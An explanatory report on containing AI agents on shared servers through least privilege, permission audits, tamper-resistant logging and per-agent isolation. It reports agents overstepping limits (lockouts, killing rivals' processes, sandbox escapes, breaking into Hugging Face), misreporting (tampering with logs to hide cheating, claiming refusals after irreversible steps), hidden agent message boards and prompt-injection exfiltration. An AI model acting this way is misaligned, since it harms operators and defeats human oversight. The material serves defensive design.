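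The graph helps most when one agent acts through another. In one of Ji and colleagues' demonstrations, a user installs a web-search agent whose hidden instructions make it ask a smart-lock agent to open the front door. The search agent can't control the lock, but the smart-lock agent can, and it obeys the message. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. A check on the last step alone would miss the attack, because it would only see a trusted agent using its own tool. SEAgent finds the path in the graph from an untrusted agent to a sensitive tool and blocks the call.

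Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the data that agents read. The attacks succeeded in 39.14% of cases against an unprotected agent, 0.82% against an earlier defence called IsolateGPT, and none against SEAgent. On a second benchmark, with instructions planted in a database, between about 50% and 80% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent, depending on the type of harm, and none succeeded against SEAgent. SEAgent raised two false alarms on harmless tasks, both among those that needed three or more tools, a false alarm rate of 5.13% for that group. Its policy checks took less than six milliseconds on average.

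The zeros are less impressive than they look, because the researchers wrote the policies with these kinds of attack in mind. They tested attacks through a second agent only in case studies. They switched the policies off in their benchmark of cooperating agents, so it doesn't show how much legitimate teamwork the policies would block. In a test that used the framework's memory component, which decides what an agent remembers from earlier requests, correct tool use fell from 72.97% to 68.29% on average, and from 74.39% to 50% on tasks that needed two tools.

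Applying SEAgent to the migration test is harder. Ji and colleagues assume that agents do not exceed their rights unless an outside attacker prompts them, but the migration agents attacked each other without one. SEAgent also labels tools, and a server agent does almost everything through one tool, the command line. If the administrator labelled the command line as an outside source that returns untrusted output and can execute sensitive operations, the policy described above would block the agent's second command, because the agent would already have received output from the first. If the administrator labelled it as local, the policy would never apply.

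SEAgent's policies can also match the text of a command, but an agent can evade them by putting the forbidden command in a script with another name. When no policy matches, SEAgent allows the action, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder recommend denying by default. The framework therefore suits agents that have many small tools. A broker could supply such tools on a server, with one label for deploying the shop and another for reading its logs. SELinux could then enforce the boundary in the kernel.

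### The migration test with fewer rights

Suppose the company's three agents receive the same contradictory orders on a server with these controls. Each agent has its own account and no sudo rule, and only the broker can change the shop's code folder.

| Tactic in the migration test | Right it needs | Control that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Killing a rival's programs in a loop | Root, or the capability to stop any process, if those programs run under another account | Separate accounts and no general sudo |
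| Locking a rival's account or making it refuse logins | Root, to change the system's account files | No general sudo and no rule for account commands |
| Removing a rival's sudo rights or group membership | Root, to change the sudo rules or the list of groups | No general sudo and no rule that can write to those files |
| Blocking a rival's SSH access | Root, to change the SSH settings, the firewall or the rival's key file | No general sudo and private home directories |
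| Replacing a rival's version of the backend | Permission to change the shop's code and restart it | A broker that accepts one migration at a time |
| Planting code that looks like a rival's work | Root, to put it among the rival's own files; no special right, to imitate the rival's style or names | Separate accounts stop the planting but not the imitation |
| Giving a killing script a harmless name, or a program a false identity | No special right | None |

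All of this is inferred from how Linux permissions work, because Anthropic reports no runs in which the agents lacked root. The inference is strong for the lockouts and the killing loops, because the kernel blocks those commands if permissions are configured correctly, however the agent reasons. Agents could still disguise their programs, but they would have much less reason to. For example, the Rust program that an Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise would have been safe from its rival's killing script even undisguised.

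The broker's effect depends on how the company writes its rules. If the broker deployed whatever it received, the Go and Rust agents could replace each other's versions all night through the official channel. If it instead held the second migration request and sent both to the administrator, the Rust agent would be told that its request was refused because of the conflict. The administrator would also learn of the contradictory orders before anyone lost access. The benefit comes partly from this information and partly from the limit on the agents' rights, so a test would have to measure the two effects separately.

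It is much less certain what the agents would do after a refusal. They might report it and stop, as some did in Anthropic's test even though they had root. They might also find a flaw that gives them root anyway, or interfere with each other in ways that need no special rights. The Mythos Preview agent's words "Since I have root" suggest that having root shaped its plan for a lockout, but one quotation can't show that the agent wouldn't have thought of the plan without it.

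### Agents that need administrative rights

Restricting rights mainly hinders agents whose job is administration. Companies use these agents to deploy software and repair servers, which requires changes that ordinary accounts can't make. Deployment is predictable enough for a broker to handle, but repair often isn't. If the disk fills up at three in the morning, the agent may have to delete another account's log files, restart the database or undo a faulty update, and the administrator can't list every such command beforehand. An agent with too few rights would have to leave the service down until somebody woke up.

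But few agents need this power, and those few need it only briefly. None of the three agents in the migration test faced an emergency. After a person approves the request, the company could give one repair agent full root for an hour and leave the others with the broker. That agent could still lock the others out during its hour, but they could not lock it out, and the administrator would know to check that agent first if an account stopped working.

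Delay is still a drawback, and refusal is not always the safe response to a problem. According to NVIDIA's stack article, a system that has to stay available may need to keep running under restrictions, rather than stop abruptly, when a security control is missing or out of date. The shop's administrator could let the repair agent restart services and return to the previous version without approval, since both steps are easy to reverse, but require approval for deletions and account changes.

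Narrow rules also take work to write and maintain. Saltzer and Schroeder included ease of use among their principles because people apply protection correctly only when doing so is easy. If the broker refuses legitimate requests several times a week, the administrator may well restore u1's old rule to stop the complaints. A company with three agents and one web shop can probably keep its rules up to date by hand. With hundreds of agents whose tasks change, it would need software to grant and withdraw rights, and that software would need root.

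## The case for auditing permissions and recording their use

An administrator who restores u1's old sudo rule to stop the complaints probably intends to remove it the following week. Such exceptions accumulate, and nobody remembers all of them. Even if an administrator chooses every right carefully, the rights on the server gradually stop matching what anybody intended. Supporters of auditing therefore want somebody to check the rights repeatedly and record how agents use them.

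OpenAI drew a similar lesson from an incident in July 2026, when agents it was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that it is not enough to establish security guarantees once, because people make mistakes, unrelated changes over days or weeks combine into a gap, and engineers alter systems without knowing that security depends on them. Agents can also change permissions. In one training run, an OpenAI agent discovered that its browser had root privileges and used it to rewrite the sudo rules in its own favour.

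The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by cybersecurity agencies from five countries, gives a hypothetical example of how drift could harm a company. The company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to trust whatever the purchasing agent does. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the purchasing agent's workflow then inherits all of that agent's access and can approve payments without setting off an alert.

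### What an audit of a shared server lists

A permission audit compares what each account can do, directly or indirectly, with what it needs to do. It covers more than the sudo rules. Suppose the company with the web shop has adopted narrow sudo rules, so that u1 may only restart the shop and u2 and u3 may not use sudo at all. It has not built a broker, so all three agents can still edit the shop's code. Six months later, an auditor goes through the server.

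| What the auditor checks | Where to look | What turns up on the example server |
|---|---|---|
| Sudo rules | `/etc/sudoers` and the folder `/etc/sudoers.d` | u1 may restart the shop; u2 and u3 have no rule |
| Groups equivalent to root | `/etc/group` | u2 is still in `docker` after a task that ended in spring |
| Programs that run as root | Background services, scheduled jobs, and program files with the same marker as sudo | A backup job starts at 02:00 every night |
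| Files that root's programs execute | The scripts that each job or service starts | The backup script belongs to the shop account |
| Files that other accounts execute | The code of each service | All three agents can edit the shop's code |
| Keys and stored passwords | Lists of accepted SSH keys, settings files, command histories | A former contractor's key still opens the root account |

The sudo rules give u3 no special rights, but u3 can run commands under the shop account by editing the shop's code. That account owns the backup script, so u3 can use it to add a command to the script. Root runs the script at 02:00, including the new command. This gives u3 control of the server without using sudo or changing a sudo rule.

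Each setting on this route had a sensible reason. The agents need to edit the code, and the backup job needs root to read every file. An employee gave the script to the shop account to keep it with the rest of the shop's files. A check of u3's own files would miss this route, because u3 cannot edit the script directly.

To find such routes, the auditor can draw the accounts as points, with an arrow from A to B whenever A can make a program run as B:

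u3 → shop → root

An account can get root if any chain of arrows leads from it to root. On this server a chain starts at each of the three agents, although the company believed that none of them could get root. u2 has an arrow straight to root through the `docker` group. The repairs are small. The administrator moves the script to a folder that only root can change, deletes the contractor's key, and removes u2 from `docker`. The administrator also ends u2's running programs, because they would otherwise keep the group's rights.

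An audit needs a written list of intended rights to compare against the rights granted, because the rules alone do not show which grants are mistakes. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends keeping a registry of trusted agents and their roles, and regularly comparing it with the agents that are running. A program can repeat the whole audit on a server every night and report only what has changed. The results should be stored on another machine because they are effectively a list of ways to get root.

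A nightly check of administrator accounts against an approved list would probably have helped OpenAI. On 26 June 2026, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory, the server that supplied software packages to OpenAI's test environment, and used it to create two administrator accounts. Responders found evidence of an unauthorised account on 5 July, nine days later, and only because Artifactory had stopped working. The nightly check would have found both accounts on the first night, although it would not have revealed the flaw.

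Agents exploited leftover keys there too. On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign proofs of identity. Six days later, agents running a different model found the key material in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read, and used it to make themselves administrators. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) mentions a similar attack in which foreign hackers used a stolen signing key to forge access tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency.

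### A separate identity for each agent

An audit describes the actions an account could take, and a log records which ones it took. A log is of little use if several agents share an account. If the three agents in the migration test had shared one, every lockout and every repair would have appeared under the same name. OpenAI deliberately gave many of its research workloads the same Artifactory credential, and removed it from new workloads after the July outage.

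With separate accounts, sudo by default records who called it, the account they wanted to act as, and the command they ran. But if u1 opens a root shell, sudo by default records only that the shell was opened, not the commands u1 then runs as root. The Linux audit system, a part of the kernel that records chosen events, fills much of this gap. It attaches a login ID to each session, and every program started from that session inherits the ID, even through sudo. The record of a killed process can then include both the account that killed it (root) and the account that had logged in (u1).

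This also fails for the route through the backup script, because root's scheduled job runs the command and u3's login isn't involved. To trace the command back to u3, the administrator would also need a record of who edited the shop's code.

Even a correct account name may not be enough to resolve a conflict like the migration test, because the administrator has to find the employees who gave the contradictory orders, and the name u2 does not identify them. The harness should therefore record who started each agent and for what task. The problem is worse when an agent borrows an employee's account. The log may then show that the account reached a system, but not whether the employee or the agent was responsible, as FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out.

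Government guidance moved towards the same position in 2026. In May, the Australian guidance advised developers to give each agent a distinct identity with its own keys. It also told organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that gives an agent passwordless root on its live shop is going against that advice.

In February 2026, the US standards body NIST published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which asked how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and how to tie each action to a person's authorisation. NIST received more than 600 responses, and in October it published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Under these principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity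 and authorization*, every agent should have an identity separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet meet every principle. It plans a detailed practical guide, but the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. (US agencies now write "SI", for super intelligence, instead of AI.) Most of this work concerns large organisations whose agents call online services with digital tokens. A company with one Linux server can give each agent its own account and key without waiting for the guide.

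Booth and colleagues also asked how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. As a partial solution, the administrator can log which rights u1 uses over a month, keep those, and remove the rest. But if no emergency occurs that month, the rights needed for repairs will look unnecessary, so somebody still has to judge which unused rights to keep.

### Logs that root cannot alter

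An agent with root can alter or delete any log stored only on the shared server. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from automatic graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors received. An agent may also delete a log because somebody asks it to. In another of the Australian guidance's scenarios, an employee asks an agent that installs updates to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

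The server should therefore send each record immediately to another machine on which no agent has an account. That machine should accept new records but not allow changes to old ones. An agent that gets root on the server can still stop the flow or send false records, but it cannot delete the record of how it got root. If records stop arriving, that should trigger an alarm. The guidance recommends running agents where they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person approves it.

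A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and the fingerprint for record number n also covers the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Here rₙ is the text of the record and ‖ means that one text follows the other. If somebody alters record 50, its fingerprint changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. An agent with root could recalculate the whole chain on its own machine, so the chain protects the log only if a copy of the latest fingerprint is kept elsewhere.

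The logging system's passwords need the same protection. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's monitoring tool.

Complete logs are too long for anyone to read. The agencies warn that agents' long chains of reasoning produce large, repetitive records from which it is hard to extract anything useful. But few events on a shared server need immediate attention:

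- an account is locked, or can no longer log in;
- the sudo rules or the membership of a privileged group change;
- a new account appears with root's rights;
- the SSH settings, the firewall or another account's login keys change;
- records stop arriving.

Every lockout method in the migration test would trigger at least one of these alarms. They would seldom go off by mistake, since the administrator normally makes such changes and knows about them. Setting them up takes little work. For example, this line makes the Linux audit system record every change to the main sudo rules file:

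`-w /etc/sudoers -p wa -k sudo-rules`

Killing a rival's program is harder to catch this way, because agents that develop software stop and restart programs all day.

### Warnings that OpenAI did not act on

OpenAI had records of its agents' misconduct weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board where agents left each other notes, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network addresses to see which services respond. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test called ExploitGym. The agents were using Artifactory to communicate and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

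After the outage, responders took Artifactory offline, blocked the flaw they knew about and restricted the requests that agents could send to the server. The tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

The alert in June came from a test in which agents were supposed to hack, so the responders may have thought the activity was normal. OpenAI says that agents can behave in new ways that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents, and that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the message board was. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Better logging would have changed little, because the responders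 had enough information in June to stop the test.

Even when OpenAI responded, its agents acted faster. On 19 July, the monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. Agents read the stored secrets at 14:43, and at 15:59 they used a kernel flaw to get root on one of the company's machines. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. An administrator who responded that slowly in the migration test would have arrived after every four-hour episode had ended, and long after the newer models had mostly settled.

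OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Even if everyone meets these limits, an hour may pass, in which a script that looks for rival programs every ten seconds can run 360 times. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring, which automatically checks agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, though it made that estimate after it knew what to look for.

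*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the main dangers of groups of agents. The obvious remedy is to let software react first, and the agencies' guidance recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. On the example server, a program on another machine could suspend the agents as soon as one locked an account, while leaving the shop running.

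If the alarm suspended only the account named in the log, an agent that learned how the alarm worked could try to get its rival suspended. In the migration test, some agents planted code that looked like a rival's work. Suspending all three agents removes the incentive to frame a rival, but it stops everyone's work until a person has looked at the records.

### What audits miss

An audit compares a system's settings with what its administrators intended, so it cannot reveal a flaw that nobody has discovered. Before the agents exploited Artifactory, a complete list of its accounts and permissions would have looked correct. An auditor can also check software versions against published flaws. This would have helped on 19 July, when the agents used a kernel flaw that was already public, but it would not have revealed the flaws in Artifactory, which had not been published.

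Harmful use of correct permissions is the larger problem for a shared server. If Anthropic's researchers intended all three migration agents to have root, an audit comparing actual permissions with intended ones would have found nothing wrong minutes before one agent locked out the others. A stricter auditor might have recommended removing root, but that remedy is least privilege, which an audit can only recommend. Some permissions are also both necessary and dangerous. An agent doing a migration must be able to replace the old program, and the same permission lets it replace a rival's new one. The log would record when each replacement happened and which account made it, but as FedScoop puts it, "visibility alone does not control behavior".

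Good records make repair easier. If u1 locks out u3, the administrator can see which account u1 locked and which rules it deleted, and restore them exactly. Records help less once an agent has had root, because it may have left a back door and then sent false records. After the July incident, OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew its agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster containing those machines.

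## The case for giving each agent its own machine

A company that finds a back door on a server shared by three agents and a web shop faces a smaller version of OpenAI's rebuilding work. It has to take the shop offline, stop all three agents and reinstall everything. If each agent had its own machine, the administrator could delete the affected one and leave the others running.

Separation also makes root much less dangerous to the other agents. An agent with root on its own virtual machine can lock every account and kill every program there, but the other agents' accounts and programs are elsewhere, so the lockouts and killing loops of the migration test would not affect them. This protection doesn't depend on the agent's intentions or on anyone predicting which commands it might misuse.

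Mistakes in the setup also do less damage. On the shared server, u3 could reach root through a backup script that belonged to the wrong account. If u3 had its own machine, the same mistake would give it root only where nobody else works. The administrator could even give it passwordless sudo, so that it could install software and change settings without asking. This avoids much of the work of writing narrow sudo rules, which is the main practical complaint against them.

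iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a post on a site about Linux and containers, recommends the same thing. It advises administrators to stop running untrusted programs on a shared kernel, because a single kernel bug is enough for a breakout. It also advises them to divide their systems so that they only have to rebuild the part that an intruder reached.

### What root reaches at each level of isolation

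Abhishek Bhardwaj, an engineer at OpenAI, compared the main ways of separating agents in a talk on 1 July 2026. He warned that a model might try to get root in an overzealous attempt to help, and he ranked the options by how much an agent would still have to overcome after getting root. The technology news site The Stack reported on the talk after the Hugging Face break-in.

Separate accounts offer no protection once an agent has root. A container offers more, because an agent could be root in its own container and still not see another agent's. In Docker's standard setup, root inside a container has the same user ID as root on the host, but fewer capabilities. The kernel can also limit the container's memory and processor time, and refuse some of its requests. But the host's kernel is the only barrier, and OpenAI's agents got past it on 19 July, when they went from a container to root on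 the host.

gVisor, an open-source tool from Google, puts another layer between the container and the kernel. Programs ask a kernel to open files or start processes through system calls. gVisor intercepts many of these calls and handles them itself, so programs in the container have much less direct contact with the host's kernel. An agent would have to take over gVisor and then find a flaw in the host's kernel as well. The price is speed, since programs that make many system calls run more slowly.

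To escape a virtual machine, an agent with root inside it would have to break the hypervisor or one of the devices the host simulates, such as a disk or network card. Bhardwaj favoured microVMs, which are stripped-down virtual machines. He said they make escape much harder, though not impossible.

| Separation | What an agent with root inside can reach | What must fail before it reaches more |
|---|---|---|
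| Separate accounts on one machine | Every account, file and program on the machine | Nothing |
| Container | Its own container and any folder the host shares with it | The host's kernel, or the container's settings |
| Container with gVisor | Its own container and any folder the host shares with it | gVisor and then the host's kernel, or the container's settings |
| Virtual machine | Its own virtual machine and any folder the host shares with it | The hypervisor or a simulated device |

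Each of these layers has flaws, including virtual machines, which OpenAI's testing agents later escaped, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

No layer helps if u3's virtual machine contains a key that logs in to the live shop as root, so what goes inside each machine matters as much as the choice of barrier.

### How Anthropic contains Claude

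In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* described three kinds of isolation in the company's products. On the claude.ai website, Claude runs code for users in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last only for the session. Claude Code works on a programmer's own computer, where it needs access to the programmer's files. It can use a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, that lets it read files, write only inside the project folder, and use the network only if the user allows it. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, at first ran entirely inside a virtual machine.

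Cowork got the strongest barrier because its users are the least able to supervise it. Unlike programmers, office workers usually can't judge whether a command is dangerous. Sandboxing also cut Claude Code's requests for permission by 84%, because an agent that can do little damage outside its sandbox doesn't need approval for each step inside it.

Anthropic keeps passwords and keys outside Cowork's virtual machine, in the keychain, the password store of the user's computer. The virtual machine gets only a token with limited rights for one session, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own access. The company reasons that "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated", whether the cause is an attacker, a careless user or the model.

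An exercise in February 2026 showed the danger of running an agent without its own machine. An Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step that sent the colleague's cloud keys to an outside server. Claude sent the keys in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the instruction came from the user, there was no reason for the model or the filters around it to block the step. Limits on which files Claude could read and where it could send data would still have stopped the theft.

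Applied to the example server, the same practice would give u1's machine one key, which lets u1 submit finished work, and no key to u2's machine, the live shop or the administrator's account.

Where the controls run also matters once an agent has root. Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms, but only the two that operate from outside its kernel would still work if an agent had root inside it. A company that gives its agents root on their own machines should therefore filter network traffic on the host, because the agent could switch off a filter inside the virtual machine.

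A secure virtual machine can still leak data if its network rules are too permissive. Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers, so its network filter allowed traffic to them. An outside researcher showed that a file with hidden instructions could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account, and the filter let them through because the destination was approved. Anthropic now accepts only requests that carry the virtual machine's own token. It says that the hypervisors, gVisor and other widely used components have been dependable, and that the failure was in a filter it wrote itself.

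Virtual machines have also made Cowork harder to run. If the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent's harness out of it and left only code execution inside. Companies that use Cowork complained that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can now collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't live monitoring. To audit agents on separate machines, an administrator has to arrange for each machine's records to be exported.

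Most of this comes from Anthropic alone, but the company reports its own failures in unusual detail. Willison (2026), who often complains that the makers of sandboxes document them poorly, called the account fantastic. However, the account mostly concerns protecting a user from one agent. Only the claude.ai containers are meant to keep different users' agents apart, and the account includes no figures on how well they do so.

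### OpenAI's sandboxes after July 2026

OpenAI's experience is a better test of separation, because its agents tried hard to get out. They ran in separate sandboxes, and those working on different tasks were supposed to have no contact. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the sandboxes could all reach Artifactory, which the agents used as a message board. An agent posted the first note on 12 May, asking other agents for a missing file. Agents later found that they could send their own requests to the internet through Artifactory, which had internet access so that it could download packages.

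The sandboxes kept the agents apart only until the agents found a server they all could use. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents never needed access to such a server. He thinks they should ask a person or agent outside the sandbox for a package, which would then appear in a folder they can only read. Agents can't leave messages in a folder they can't write to. Even folder names were enough for OpenAI's agents, which used them to build a new message board after the company wiped the first.

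On 20 July, the day it connected its agents to the break-in, OpenAI began to change the sandboxes. It required every workload on the affected research platform to run in a microVM, and at first it blocked all their outgoing network connections. It also cut the platform off from Artifactory, then removed Artifactory.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) extended the requirement for stronger isolation to software that an agent could compromise through its output, as well as to the code that agents run. OpenAI also rearranged its networks so that an agent could not reach the internet just by taking over one program or service. A month after the incident, a significant number of workloads had still not moved to the new environments, and OpenAI said the work had delayed its research at great cost.

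OpenAI had replaced the live internet with an offline copy of web pages for its agents to browse, but on 20 September an agent found a way out through a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the improvements made after July were insufficient. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models and set teams of its own agents to attack the sandboxes. It resumed training on 1 October, according to the statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

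The testing agents found no way to the internet that was both easy to use and hidden from OpenAI's monitoring. But OpenAI had kept a few connections for logging, performance measurements and authentication, and in almost every one the agents found flaws that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI has since patched the software and tightened the network limits. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the resulting design as an offline world surrounded by several layers of isolation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, still lists sandboxes as the safeguard for models under research.

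The flaws in the logging connections complicate the earlier advice to send every record to another machine. If agents on separate machines send logs to one server, they still share that server. It should do nothing but accept records, so that no agent can read what another has sent or use the server to reach the network.

OpenAI's agents were a severe test of isolation because many had reduced safeguards and instructions to hack software, and they ran in large numbers for weeks. Three agents rewriting a web shop are far less likely to attack a hypervisor or a logging server, so an ordinary virtual machine would probably contain them. Problems are more likely to come from their having to work on the same shop.

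### Where separate agents still meet

In the migration test, every agent had its own virtual machine, and no agent is reported to have attacked another's. They fought on a fourth one, which ran the backend. If a company gives each agent a private machine but lets all of them log in to the live server, it protects the agents' tools and files from one another but leaves the server exposed.

Some tasks don't require agents to work on a shared target. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, each from its own virtual machine, and shared their findings on a forum. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (units of text that a model processes). Agents working independently found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. About half of the group's flaws were in code that the independent agents had not been told to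 search. In the code that both searched, the two methods found about as many flaws per token. If one agent in the group missed a flaw, it did not harm the others' work, so the agents had little reason to interfere with each other.

A migration is different because the shop can only have one backend at the end, but the agents don't have to work on the live copy to produce it. Each can have a full copy of the code and a test database on its own machine, and build its version there. When it finishes, it opens a pull request, a proposal to add its changes to the company's main copy. Automatic tests run on the proposal, a reviewer reads it and accepts or rejects it, and a separate program installs the accepted version on the live server, where no agent has an account.

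If the company's three agents each had their own machine and had orders to use Go, Rust and TypeScript respectively, the administrator would find three pull requests the next morning. No agent could have stopped another's program. The administrator could then run each version on its own machine and compare them under the same load before choosing one to serve customers.

This only works if the agents can't accept their own proposals or change the tests and review rules. Otherwise, the Go and Rust agents could keep replacing each other's versions in the main copy. The reviewer also has to look for conflicting orders, since Git won't reliably find them. Git warns about overlapping changes to the same part of a file. But if the Go and Rust agents put their versions in different folders and both deleted the old Python code, Git might combine the two without a warning and leave the company with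 two backends.

Agents are also not very good yet at working together from separate machines. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours, each on its own virtual machine, with a shared repository and a forum. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the share fell most steeply for the older models. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they closed few of them. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

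Newer models merged most of their proposals, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by not working together, since a typical agent wrote nearly all of the code in the files it worked on. Only Sonnet 5 shared files heavily and still got most of its work merged. Every model built poor games. The agents also had a common goal, so the experiment can't show whether agents with contradictory orders would respect a review process. It does suggest that giving agents separate copies of the code turns many conflicts into wasted work, which costs a company money but doesn't lock anybody out.

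Review is harder to scale than the machines. The Opus 4.6 agents' 980 pull requests came to one every 44 seconds for 12 hours, faster than anyone could read them. A tired reviewer might approve them as readily as Claude Code's users approved its requests for permission. A company can have an agent do a preliminary review, but that agent then decides which proposals go forward, so the others have a reason to try to influence it. Once an accepted proposal is in the main copy, every agent that updates its own copy runs the new code on its own machine. Careless review would let one agent's harmful code reach all the others without any agent logging in to another's machine.

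Separate copies use more memory and disk space and take longer to start, because each virtual machine runs its own kernel and needs its own database. The extra load is trivial for three agents but not for hundreds. If the company also copies its customer database to three machines so that the agents can test properly, it creates three more places from which customers' data can leak. Made-up data avoids this risk but may not reveal faults that real orders would cause.

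Cutting the machines off from the internet completely costs much more. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said that physically disconnecting AI data centres would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world, and he doubted the extra security would justify it. A web shop doesn't need to go that far, because its agents can usually work with just the code repository and a read-only supply of packages.

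A cheaper alternative is to give each agent its own Git worktree, a separate working folder attached to the same repository. knowledge-space, an unsigned collection of technical notes, recommends this to keep agents from accidentally editing each other's files or disturbing each other's builds. But the agents still share a kernel, and often an account, so a hostile agent can still open another's folder or kill its programs.

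Separate machines help least with repairs to the live server, because a repair agent can't clear a full disk by working on a copy. The administrator can still limit the server to one repair agent at a time. If two agents have to work there at once, for example one restoring the database while the other reverses a faulty update, they share a kernel, and the company must again limit their rights and rely on them to behave well when they get in each other's way.

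## The case for changing how agents behave in a conflict

An agent with root may have a good reason to lock another account. If an intruder has taken over u2 and is copying the customer database, a competent administrator would lock u2 at once. But if u2's agent has only followed orders to replace the Go backend with a Rust one, locking u2 shuts out a colleague for doing its job. The kernel runs the lock command for root in both cases, so when a repair agent is the only administrator on duty, it has to tell them apart itself.

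People who want to improve the agents' conduct see the lockouts as a symptom of that conduct. Without root, the three migration agents would probably still have mistaken each other for saboteurs, and their users' orders would still have clashed. An agent that recognised the clash could have reported it, whatever rights it had.

### Anthropic's explanation of the conflicts

Anthropic suspects that agents need two things to settle a conflict by themselves. One is thoughtfulness, meaning that a model consistently considers what other agents know and want, and predicts how they will react. A thoughtful Rust agent that found its program gone would consider that somebody might have asked for a Go version. It would also expect the Go agent to put up defences if the Rust agent killed the Go program.

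The other factor is the judgement to stop and ask a human when the situation is ambiguous. Anthropic calls autonomy "dual-use" because developers want agents to work unsupervised for hours and get past obstacles, but an agent with that habit may treat a colleague as another obstacle. Anthropic suspects that both factors matter but did not test them separately.

An agent can be thoughtful without leaving the decision to a human. The Mythos 5 agent that proposed a performance contest understood its rivals well enough to choose a test that they would accept and that Rust would probably win, but no human chose the winner.

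Anthropic also claims that "Coordination doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level". Its main evidence is that the Mythos models often locked others out before reaching a truce. But some of its other results show coordination improving with capability. In one experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates, and could identify the better one only by pooling facts that each agent held privately. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. Mythos 5 also reached the most truces in the migration test. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a more capable model may coordinate better but an operator can't count on it.

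*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) provides evidence for the weaker claim. It examines four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious software package. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Sonnet 5 in 12%. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated tester kept trying to provoke bad behaviour, and in every harmful run the model believed that the situation was partly or wholly fake. Still, the model that did best in one kind of conflict did worst in another.

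*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that agents should sometimes abandon, found that knowing when to stop was largely independent of the ability to complete tasks. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Some agents took an irreversible step and then claimed to have refused.

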